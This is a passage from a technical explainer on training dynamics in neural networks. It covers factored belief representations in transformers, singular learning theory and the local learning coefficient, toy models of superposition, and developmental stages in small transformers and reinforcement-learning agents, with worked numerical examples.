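overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ, for i from 1 to k

where the θᵢ are the k principal angles between two subspaces. The score is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Over training it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only when the team counted the first two directions of each subspace. This agrees with the theory, in which each belief varies in exactly two dimensions.

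The separation starts before the first layer, in the embedding matrix that turns each token into a vector. After training, only about 12 directions of this matrix carried appreciable weight. That is the number needed to place the symbols of each process at the corners of its own figure, with two dimensions for each of the three triangles and three for each of the two tetrahedra. This structure was absent at initialisation, so the network learned during training to split the 432 tokens, which are arbitrary integers, into the symbols they encode.

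The factors don't have to be fully independent for this to work. In another experiment, the factors formed a chain in which each process's behaviour depended on the symbols that earlier processes had just emitted. An observer sees those symbols, so the beliefs remain conditionally independent, and the transformer again used about ten dimensions.

### Learning the less accurate form first

In the experiments so far, the factored form loses no accuracy. To test a case where it does, the team at Simplex replaced each token, with probability ε, with a different token chosen at random. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine. A token that is misleading about one factor is probably misleading about the others too, so the beliefs about the factors become correlated.

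The two-factor example shows how a factored representation can lose accuracy. Suppose all four combinations start out equally likely, a genuine token reveals both states, and half of all tokens are pure noise. After a token that indicates state a for both factors, the correct belief is 0.625 for that combination and 0.125 for each of the other three. A factored representation records only that each factor has a 75 percent chance of being in state a. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.0625 for both factors being in state b, which is half the correct value.

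The team trained transformers at seven noise levels between 0.1 and 50 percent. Every time, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps, although a higher-dimensional representation would have allowed better predictions. At noise levels up to 5 percent, the activations stayed close to ten dimensions. At 10 percent and above, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the missing information. Even at the highest noise levels, the spread of variance at the end of training looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

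Optimal prediction alone doesn't explain why the networks began with the factored form, so some property of the learning process must account for it. Without noise, the factored and joint forms both preserve every distinction an ideal predictor needs, so computational mechanics gives no reason to expect one over the other. With noise, the theory favours the joint form, but the networks still began with the factored one.

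The result also limits the claim from the earlier quantum experiments that networks represent the smallest linear description of a process. For five independent factors, that description has 243 dimensions. Its entries are products of the separate beliefs, and a linear map can't compute those products from the factored form. The network appears to represent the smallest linear description of each factor, but not of the process as a whole.

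The team attributes the early factored stage to an inductive bias of the architecture, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others. Other explanations are plausible. The factored form captures much of the predictable structure in few directions, so gradient descent may reach it first and add the weaker correlations later, perhaps after lingering near a saddle point. The transformer's output layer may also favour the factored form, because it builds logits by adding up contributions, and when the factors are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one for each factor. The noise experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

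A plain recurrent network with 32 units per layer matched the transformer, with ten components explaining about 95 percent of the variance. With 64 units per layer, it needed about 16 components, and an LSTM spread its activations across more dimensions even with 32 units. A plain recurrent network with 256 units had enough room for the joint form but still ended up much closer to the factored one. A linear probe could recover the five beliefs from all of these networks. Several architectures therefore seem to learn some kind of factoring, but the sharp collapse to the minimum number of dimensions may be more typical of transformers.

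All of these data came from a few small processes with known rules. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) calls this a toy setup and instead studies a 110-million-parameter transformer trained on generated prose. In real text, nobody knows in advance what the factors are or how independent they are.

### Ten million steps, and then a hundred million

Most of these experiments cover early training. Farrugia-Roberts instead followed the Mess3 geometry for as long as possible. The main experiment used 16 small transformers of about 142,000 parameters, each trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment. Every batch contained newly generated sequences, so the networks could not memorise a fixed dataset.

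Farrugia-Roberts tracked the probe error and the excess loss, which is the network's loss minus the loss an ideal Bayesian predictor would have on the same held-out sequences. Both fell roughly as power laws, meaning that each tenfold increase in training divided each quantity by about the same factor as the previous one. The reconstructed fractal sharpened gradually, with no single moment at which it formed.

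The fit to a power law is loose. Each curve seems to have several stretches with different slopes, and Farrugia-Roberts claims only that improvement was smooth, continual and roughly followed a power law for about the first 30 million steps. The excess loss also dipped slightly below zero at times. No predictor can beat the ideal one on average, but a predictor can beat it by chance on a particular batch of 1,024 sequences. The smallest differences late in training are therefore hard to interpret.

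Farrugia-Roberts also trained one transformer for 100 million steps. In this run, mentioned earlier, the probe error rose and began to level off. The error would have kept falling if the activations had been steadily approaching the ideal beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts proposed a toy model of how the error could rise if the activations were instead approaching a representation close to those beliefs.

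In this toy model, γ(n) stands for the activations after n steps, α for the representation they approach, and β for the ideal one, which lies a small distance δ away, so that β = α + δ. The squared distance to α shrinks as a power law:

‖γ(n) − α‖² = A n^(−E)

A probe fitted to the ideal beliefs measures the distance to β instead:

‖β − γ(n)‖² = A n^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α) · δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term is so large that the error looks like a power law. Eventually only the last term remains, and the error levels off at ‖δ‖². In between, the middle term can push the error below that final level if the network approaches α from β's side.

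In a one-dimensional example, α is at 0, β is at 1, and the network's position after n steps is 10/√n, which corresponds to A = 100 and E = 1.

| Steps | Squared distance to α | Squared distance to β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The network moves closer to its actual destination, α, throughout training, but its error measured against the ideal, β, falls to zero and then rises towards 1. In a space with many dimensions, the path would normally pass beside β rather than through it, so the lowest error would be above zero. If the network approached α from the opposite side, the error would fall to its final level without dipping below it.

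Farrugia-Roberts worked out this model after seeing the error turn upward, at about 50 million steps, and used it to predict the approximate plateau before it appeared. The prediction supports the model only modestly, because it was qualitative and concerned a single run. The model didn't match the measured curve when Farrugia-Roberts assumed a constant angle between δ and the path and fitted the remaining quantities. The upturn in error doesn't show that the network's predictions got worse, because a representation suited to the network's own limits could predict better than a closer copy of the ideal beliefs.

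The larger hypothesis behind this work is that networks improve predictably with scale because their internal structure changes predictably. So far the evidence is a correlation, and on Mess3 both errors would fall together whether the geometry improved the predictions or merely reflected them. To establish causation, an experimenter would have to disturb the geometry during training and check whether the loss rose. Farrugia-Roberts leaves developing such methods to future work.

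## Singular learning theory: structure changes when accuracy outweighs complexity

Singular learning theory (SLT) ranks the possible solutions to a task by how well they fit the data and how much of weight space they occupy. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it as a theory of Bayesian learning and set it out in a 2009 book. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus, and their colleagues have since used it to study how networks develop during training. SLT predicts that simple, inaccurate solutions give way to complex, accurate ones as data accumulate, whereas computational mechanics predicts no such order.

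### Many weights, one function

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights give different predictions and every small change in the weights alters the predictions at a nonzero rate. A straight line y = ax + b is regular because any change to the slope or intercept gives a different line. Models that fail either condition are singular, and neural networks fail both.

Many networks pass each neuron's input through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Two layers with no nonlinearity between them allow even more such changes, because their matrix product W₂W₁ equals (W₂G)(G⁻¹W₁) for any invertible matrix G.

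Some of the freedom depends on what the network has learned. If the weights out of a neuron are all zero, the weights into it can take any values without affecting the output. A solution that leaves many neurons unused can therefore usually vary in more directions than one that relies on all of them, which links the shape of the loss to the network's internal structure.

### Measuring complexity by volume

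To put a number on this freedom, take a solution w* and a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and Watanabe showed that it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the local learning coefficient (LLC) when it describes the neighbourhood of one solution. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in that case, λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved.

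Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. This loss is flatter near its minimum, so more values of w keep it below ε.

With two weights and a loss of (u + v)², every point on the line u = −v has zero loss. The region where the loss is below ε is a strip along this line, with a width proportional to √ε. The loss constrains only one direction, so λ is 1/2, as if there were only one weight.

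| Loss | Low-loss region | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Wider interval | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | Disc | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | Strip across the square from −1 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 |

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the loss a²b² as an example in which the logarithm matters. The two-weight network described earlier would have this loss if the correct output were always zero. The loss is zero on both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. Within the square where a and b each range from −1 to 1, the region's area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

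In a regular model with d weights, λ is always d/2, so it can't distinguish one solution from another. In a singular model it can be lower and can differ between solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a formula for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. With d inputs, p outputs and K neurons, a typical solution has

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

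as long as the network isn't wide enough to represent every possible quadratic function. Each neuron has d + p weights, and the rescaling freedom removes one. Under some further conditions, a solution that uses only some of its neurons has the same formula with the smaller number in place of K. In these networks, λ comes close to counting the working parts.

### Accuracy against volume

The posterior weight given earlier, φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)), falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, when the loss rises by 1/n and the prior stays the same. Most of the probability near a solution therefore belongs to weights within about 1/n of its loss. When m is 1, these weights have a volume proportional to n^(−λ), so the solution's total probability is roughly proportional to exp(−nL) n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total:

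F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The full formula also includes a term in log log n, which is zero when m is 1, and a constant that depends partly on the prior. The formula is exact only as n approaches infinity, but researchers apply it at finite n.

For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20.

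| Examples | Free energy of simple solution | Free energy of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 |
| 14,360 | 1,483.9 | 1,483.8 |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,998.1 |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 |

The complex solution's free energy is 15 log n higher than the simple solution's because of its complexity, and 0.01n lower because of its accuracy. The accuracy term grows faster, so it eventually outweighs the complexity term. The two are equal when n / log n = 15 / 0.01 = 1,500, at about 14,360 examples. The switch is fairly sharp because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. With 500 fewer examples, the simple solution is nearly 90 times as probable as the complex one, and with 500 more, the complex one is about 90 times as probable as the simple one.

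In general, if one solution is more accurate by ΔL and more complex by Δλ, the switch comes when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

Large gains in accuracy that add little complexity therefore come first. Each successive switch must improve accuracy less per unit of added complexity than the one before. A solution that is both less accurate and more complex than another is never preferred, though the constant terms can create exceptions at small n.

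Complexity can also fall during training. *Patterning* (2026) describes how, between two solutions with equal loss, the simpler one, which has the smaller learning coefficient λ, is favored because its free energy is lower by Δλ log n. A network that first fits its training data in a complicated way could therefore move to a simpler solution without any improvement in training loss.

### Estimating the learning coefficient at a checkpoint

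Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander near a checkpoint w*. They sample weights from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second pulls the samples back towards the checkpoint with a strength set by γ. The estimate is

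λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

The loss w² shows why this works. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the pull is weak enough to ignore, the sampled weights follow a bell curve, and the average of w² is 1/(2 × 1,086), or about 0.00046. Multiplying by 1,086 gives 1/2, the correct value. For w⁴, the average rise in loss is half as large, so the estimate is 1/4. For (u + v)², samples also move along the flat line, but this doesn't change the loss, so the estimate is still 1/2. A strong pull would hold the samples too close to the checkpoint and make the estimate too low.

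Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. Each sample takes about as much computation as one training step.

The estimate assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss on the whole data distribution, that n is large, and that the sampler explores the neighbourhood without leaving it. In practice, researchers use the same training data to find the minimum and to estimate its complexity. The loss is still falling at most checkpoints, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient.

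Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. These are among the few networks whose learning coefficients mathematicians have worked out. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima found by ordinary training. *From Global to Local* later obtained better estimates for these networks using samplers that adapt the step size for each weight.

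The true local learning coefficient is unknown for most networks, so estimates of it are mainly useful for comparing similar runs. In ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. The training loss had reached zero in most of these runs, so the estimate showed a difference that the training loss did not.

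Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found one case that roughly matched theory and one that didn't. The first was a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width r, for which theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2. The estimates of λ followed this curve's shape, but with coefficients 13 to 14 percent too small.

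The second case used polynomials, which are regular, so λ should be about half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval allows different coefficients to give the same function. This can't be exactly true, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have identical coefficients. A likelier cause is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so changing their coefficients barely changes the loss. The largest polynomials also had about 1,000 coefficients but only 500 data points, so their coefficients could change in many directions without changing the measured loss at all.

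### A network whose solutions are polygons

To test the theory of switches, researchers need a network whose solutions they can list. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, supplied one while studying how networks store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. Their network compresses its input x into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it:

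x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and b holds one bias per feature. When feature i is active, it also affects the output for feature j by an amount that depends on the dot product W_i · W_j. If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, this product is negative and the ReLU can remove the interference. A negative bias can cancel some of the positive interference. The remaining interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two features are seldom active at the same time.

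When a network has two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance, the best arrangement depends on how sparse the features are. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two opposing pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

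Elhage and colleagues also watched a larger version train. Its features jumped between arrangements, and the loss fell suddenly at the same moments. The researchers suspected that the smooth loss curves of bigger models consist of many small jumps like these.

Chen and colleagues studied a version with six features and two dimensions, in which exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. The network has 18 weights, including biases. They catalogued 18 families of critical points, where the gradient is zero, and could calculate the loss at each. Most of the important ones are regular polygons.

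In the pentagon, five columns have length 1.17 and sit 72 degrees apart, each with a bias of −0.28. If one of these features has the value 1, the network outputs 1.09 for it, 0.14 for each of its two neighbours and zero for the rest. It does not store the sixth feature. The hexagon stores all six features, but with more interference between neighbours.

For the pentagon and hexagon, λ is half the number of independent directions that raise the loss. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, but the other 17 directions all raise it, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5. The pentagon's unused feature leaves two more weights and a bias free to vary, which lowers λ to 14/2, or 7.

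| Solution | Treatment of the six features | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a guess | Stores four, guesses the average for one, ignores one | About 5.8 (estimate) | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | Stores five, ignores one | 7 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon with a guess | Stores five, guesses the average for one | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | Stores six | 8.5 | 0.048 |

The guess is a constant output of 1/12, the average value of a feature that is active one time in six. It reduces the loss, but it raises λ because the bias must now equal 1/12 and the feature's column must be zero.

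### From the pentagon to the hexagon

The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. The difference in their free energies is zero when

−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75 = 0

The first two terms come from the losses and learning coefficients. The constant comes from the prior, which favours small weights and so penalises the hexagon's longer columns. The solution is n ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each of several sizes, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

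This match is good evidence that the theory of posterior switches works at moderate n, although the formula is exact only in the limit. But the prediction depends heavily on the constant, without which the predicted switch would come near 445 examples. The researchers assumed that most of the constant came from the prior because the theory provides little information about such terms, so the match may overstate the method's accuracy. Below about 400 examples, they had trouble assigning samples to polygons and didn't expect the formula to be reliable.

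They also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. In one experiment they started 30 runs near a square, so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions, and about a quarter showed a transition. In another they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus in the loss matched the catalogued solutions. One route went from a defective square, in which one output never fires, to the square with a guess, then the pentagon, then the pentagon with a guess.

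No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one switch Chen and colleagues had confirmed in the posterior. They suggest the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier, which would make the move possible but improbable at each step.

### The conjecture linking posterior and training

Chen and colleagues call their conjecture about training the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It requires each transition seen in training to match a posterior switch between the same two solutions at some number of examples, but a posterior switch need not appear as a transition in training. In their analysis, all the observed transitions probably have such a switch, except two between defective squares. For those two, any switch would occur at so few examples that small errors in λ or the constant could mean it doesn't exist.

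The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it sounds. If a transition lowers the loss and raises λ, the formula gives a crossing at some n, provided the constants don't prevent it. In this catalogue, solutions with lower loss nearly always have higher λ, so almost any drop in the loss would count as support.

The two kinds of transition correspond only loosely. By the formula, adding the guess to the pentagon lowers its free energy only above about 1,600 examples, yet training runs made this move with 1,000. At that size, the pentagon with a guess has a higher free energy than the plain pentagon, and both have a much higher free energy than the hexagon, which training never reached. The hypothesis includes no way to convert between training time and the number of examples.

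The estimates of λ are also imprecise. Chen and colleagues estimated 7.7 for the pentagon (true value 7), 9.9 for the pentagon with a guess (8.5) and 9.0 for the hexagon (8.5). The estimate of 9.9 is above the maximum possible for a solution with 18 weights, which is 18/2 = 9. For the least constrained solutions, they needed sampling steps a hundred times smaller than for the hexagon. Tracking λ through training requires one setting for every checkpoint, and this made some estimates negative, although the ranking of solutions was still broadly right.

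*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that singular learning theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to stages in ordinary training is a conjecture. The paper extends the pattern to reinforcement learning, where regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) falls rapidly as the estimated LLC rises rapidly. *Math for AI safety* says it is a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

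Researchers usually leave this question open when they apply SLT to larger networks, including the small transformers in which they have measured stages of development. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the approach as treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as if it were one of the competing solutions of a Bayesian model. The objection that gradient descent isn't Bayesian applies to this step, not to the theorem about posteriors.

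### Can free energy predict the wait?

Even if training eventually moves to the solution with lower free energy, the formula doesn't predict how long that will take. For a similar problem, chemists use the Arrhenius law, in which the expected wait for a reaction grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada tested an analogous rule for training, in which the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the difference in free energy between the old solution and the new one.

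The first test used grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on 40 percent of all possible pairs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Only 168 grokked. A line fitted to these runs had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but the line explained little of the variation. The direction of the predicted effect is also unclear, because the formula as printed implies a positive slope if the effective temperature is positive.

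The second test used 60 toy models of superposition, and this time the slope was positive. But the sign depended on how Lakkapragada identified transitions in the loss curve, and a cruder method without smoothing gave a negative slope. The waiting times also fell into three clusters, possibly because of the detection method. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

A weak result is unsurprising, because in the Arrhenius law the rate depends on the energy barrier between two states, not the difference in energy between them. A reaction that releases a lot of energy can still be slow if the barrier is high. Lakkapragada had no way to measure a free-energy barrier and lists this as a problem for future work.

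In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) found a much cleaner law in a deep linear network with 170 parameters, small enough to calculate the barrier in the loss. They trained it with a penalty on large weights, which creates traps where the network has learned only some of the features in the data. A run that started from random weights learned both features in about ten epochs, while one that started in a trap with a single feature took about 5,500.

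Here the noise in gradient descent acts like heat, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape time was almost exactly linear in the inverse of this temperature (R² = 0.991). However, the slope implied a barrier of about 0.15, about fifty times the height of the lowest pass out of the trap. They attribute the difference to the network's many other dimensions, which affect how easily a noisy run reaches the pass. If they are right, predicting the escape time requires knowing the volume of weights around the route as well as the height of the loss along it.

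## Stages of development measured in small transformers

Chen and colleagues could test the free-energy formula on their 18-weight network because they had a list of its solutions. Nobody has such a list for a transformer with millions of weights, so researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators have estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and looked for changes in the network wherever the estimate changed. They mostly matched the theory to changes they had already observed, but a few experiments tested predictions made in advance.

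### Finding stages in the LLC curve

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two small transformers. The first was a language model with about three million weights. It had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The second had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression in context. Each input was a series of points (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict each y. The rule changed with every input, so the model had to infer it from the earlier points.

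The researchers smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero, so each stage is a period of rising or falling LLC between two brief plateaus. This procedure requires no knowledge of what the model is learning, and the researchers looked for changes in behaviour and structure only after drawing the boundaries.

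| Model | Steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions; learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token; LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn in context |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | None |
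| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts roughly zero for every point |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the context |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs but worsens on unusually large ones; LLC falls |
| Regression | After 320,000 | None |

Both models began with the best prediction available without context. For the regression model, this was zero, because the hidden rules average to zero. The language model's predictions most closely matched word-pair frequencies at about step 900. During the language model's second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's output had changed measurably.

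The periods of falling LLC are hard to explain. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall, but they have no clear explanation for the language model. The regression model's loss was still improving as its LLC fell, so the later solution was both simpler and more accurate. Bayesian learning therefore gives little reason to expect the earlier solution to come first. Gradient descent may have been unable to reach the later solution sooner. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

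The researchers used the LLC to find boundaries, as the theory suggested, and then matched changes to them, so the theory did not predict any of these stages in advance. Someone with enough measurements can find a change in almost any stretch of training, so the match is only suggestive. It is somewhat stronger evidence because other training runs had similar boundaries and because, in the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not reveal the boundaries. Despite the word "drives" in the paper's title, the researchers leave it to future work to establish whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

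### Measuring one attention head

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part of it changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore restricted the measurement in two ways. To measure a single component, they froze all the other weights and let the sampler vary only that component. To measure a component's role in one kind of data, they also replaced the training data with data of that kind.

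They applied this to the same three-million-weight language model. The LLC curves of its attention heads started out alike and separated during training. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape recovered the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, which may have gaps between them. In the second layer, heads with a higher final LLC had memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower final LLC followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets.

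Wang and colleagues then predicted that induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on the full training data, because code contains many repeated names and phrases, and that heads specialised in multigrams rare in code would have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on the full training data, but on code one had a clearly higher LLC than the other. The researchers inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. An ablation supported this inference. The model's predictions that worsened most without the head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on the other head.

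The researchers used the same method to find a previously undescribed circuit. They suspected that the two layers would begin to work together on complex multigrams once the model surpassed what a one-layer transformer can do, at around 6,500 to 8,500 steps. To test this, they used the outputs of a trained one-layer transformer as data and measured how much each head still contributed to predicting the simpler patterns that such a model can learn. During that period, the local learning coefficient (LLC) began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads and rise in the second layer's. The fall was unexpected because ablations indicated that the first-layer heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams.

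Ablations at different checkpoints suggested that the first-layer heads had stopped handling some simple multigrams and instead supplied information to the second layer. At step 8,500, one first-layer head handled its own set of multigrams. By the end of training, removing it damaged bracket matching, in which a particular second-layer head specialised. Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only where that second-layer head read them. The loss rose on nested brackets, starting at about the expected time, while the effect on simple parentheses was small by the end of training. They call this combination of heads across the two layers the multigram circuit.

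These predictions came before their tests, but they came from interpreting the LLC as the amount of information a head holds and from knowledge of what one-layer transformers can do, not from the free-energy formula.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

The free-energy formula has a more direct role in Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They also trained transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from a series of points, but each rule came from a fixed list of M rules. This allows two good strategies. The specialised one memorises the list and averages its rules, giving more weight to those that fit the points seen so far. If t_m is a rule on the list and σ² is the variance of the noise, its estimate is

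t̂ = Σ w_m t_m / Σ w_m, where w_m = exp(−Σ (y_j − t_m · x_j)² / 2σ²)

The general strategy is ridge regression, which fits a line to the points while penalising large coefficients. It ignores the list:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and Y holds their outputs.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose the list contains only the rules y = x and y = −x, the noise variance is 0.125, and the first point is x = 1, y = 0.3. The specialised strategy estimates a slope of 0.98, because y = x fits the point much better than y = −x. Ridge regression estimates 0.3 / 1.125, or 0.27. The first estimate is far better if the rule came from the list, but the second is better if the rule was new and had a slope of 0.3.

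For any finite list, the specialised strategy has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows. Carroll and colleagues trained models on lists of 1 to 32,768 rules, and one model on an unlimited supply. With very short lists, the models went straight to the specialised strategy. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their performance on new rules improved and then got worse. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

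Other researchers had already reported the temporary general solution, so the theory didn't predict it. Carroll and colleagues explain it with the condition for a switch given earlier, n / log n = Δλ / ΔL. A longer list should make the specialised solution more complex, which raises Δλ, and reduce its advantage in loss, ΔL. Both changes delay the switch. With a short list, the specialised solution should be simpler and more accurate than the general one, so the general one should never appear.

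These trends in loss and complexity could be tested, unlike the event itself, and they mostly held. The gap in loss narrowed as M grew. The estimated LLC of models that ended with the specialised solution rose with M, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the list length where the temporary general solution first appeared. Above 32 rules, the estimated LLC unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the models only approximated the specialised strategy. The comparison also relies on separate, fully trained models, and uses those trained on long lists to represent the general solution.

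The formula implies that the specialised solution should always prevail eventually, since it always has the lower loss, but it never did above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the runs were too short, the models were too small, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in a way that matters here.

### From simple to complex behaviour in reinforcement learning

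*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free-energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. The samples are trajectories (the agent's attempts at a task), and regret replaces the loss. The proof covers cases where no attempt can do better than the best expected result from its starting position. This condition holds when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy.

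The researchers derived two predictions for ordinary training: regret should drop suddenly between plateaus, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Such stages were already known in reinforcement learning, so the second prediction is more informative. To test it, they trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random position in the rest.

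The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the mean LLC estimate was 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, with sharp rises at the transitions. During the last phase, the estimate drifted down while the policy barely changed. This fits the formula, which favors the simpler of two equally good solutions.

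The formula correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not which policies would appear or when. The researchers also chose this setting because it gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. When they reduced the penalty for slow routes, the second policy took longer to appear, and in some settings the mouse skipped it. The delay fits the formula, in which a smaller gain in regret postpones the switch, but it is weak evidence because a smaller gain also tends to mean a smaller gradient, which could itself cause the delay.

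### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component of the network responds to a small shift in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the idea from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility describes how a material responds to a weak magnetic field. Suppose a fraction h of the training data is replaced with new data, such as code. The loss changes from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Let φ be the rise in the original loss when only the weights of component C vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ:

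χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The second form is useful because researchers can calculate it from samples around the existing checkpoint without retraining on the new data.

Suppose a component has a single weight v, and the loss is v² on the original data and 2v² on code. Replacing a small fraction h of the data with code changes the loss to (1 + h)v². This narrows the valley around v = 0, so the average of v² falls and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but the two are only loosely related. In this example, the LLC stays at 1/2 for any positive h, even though the susceptibility is negative.

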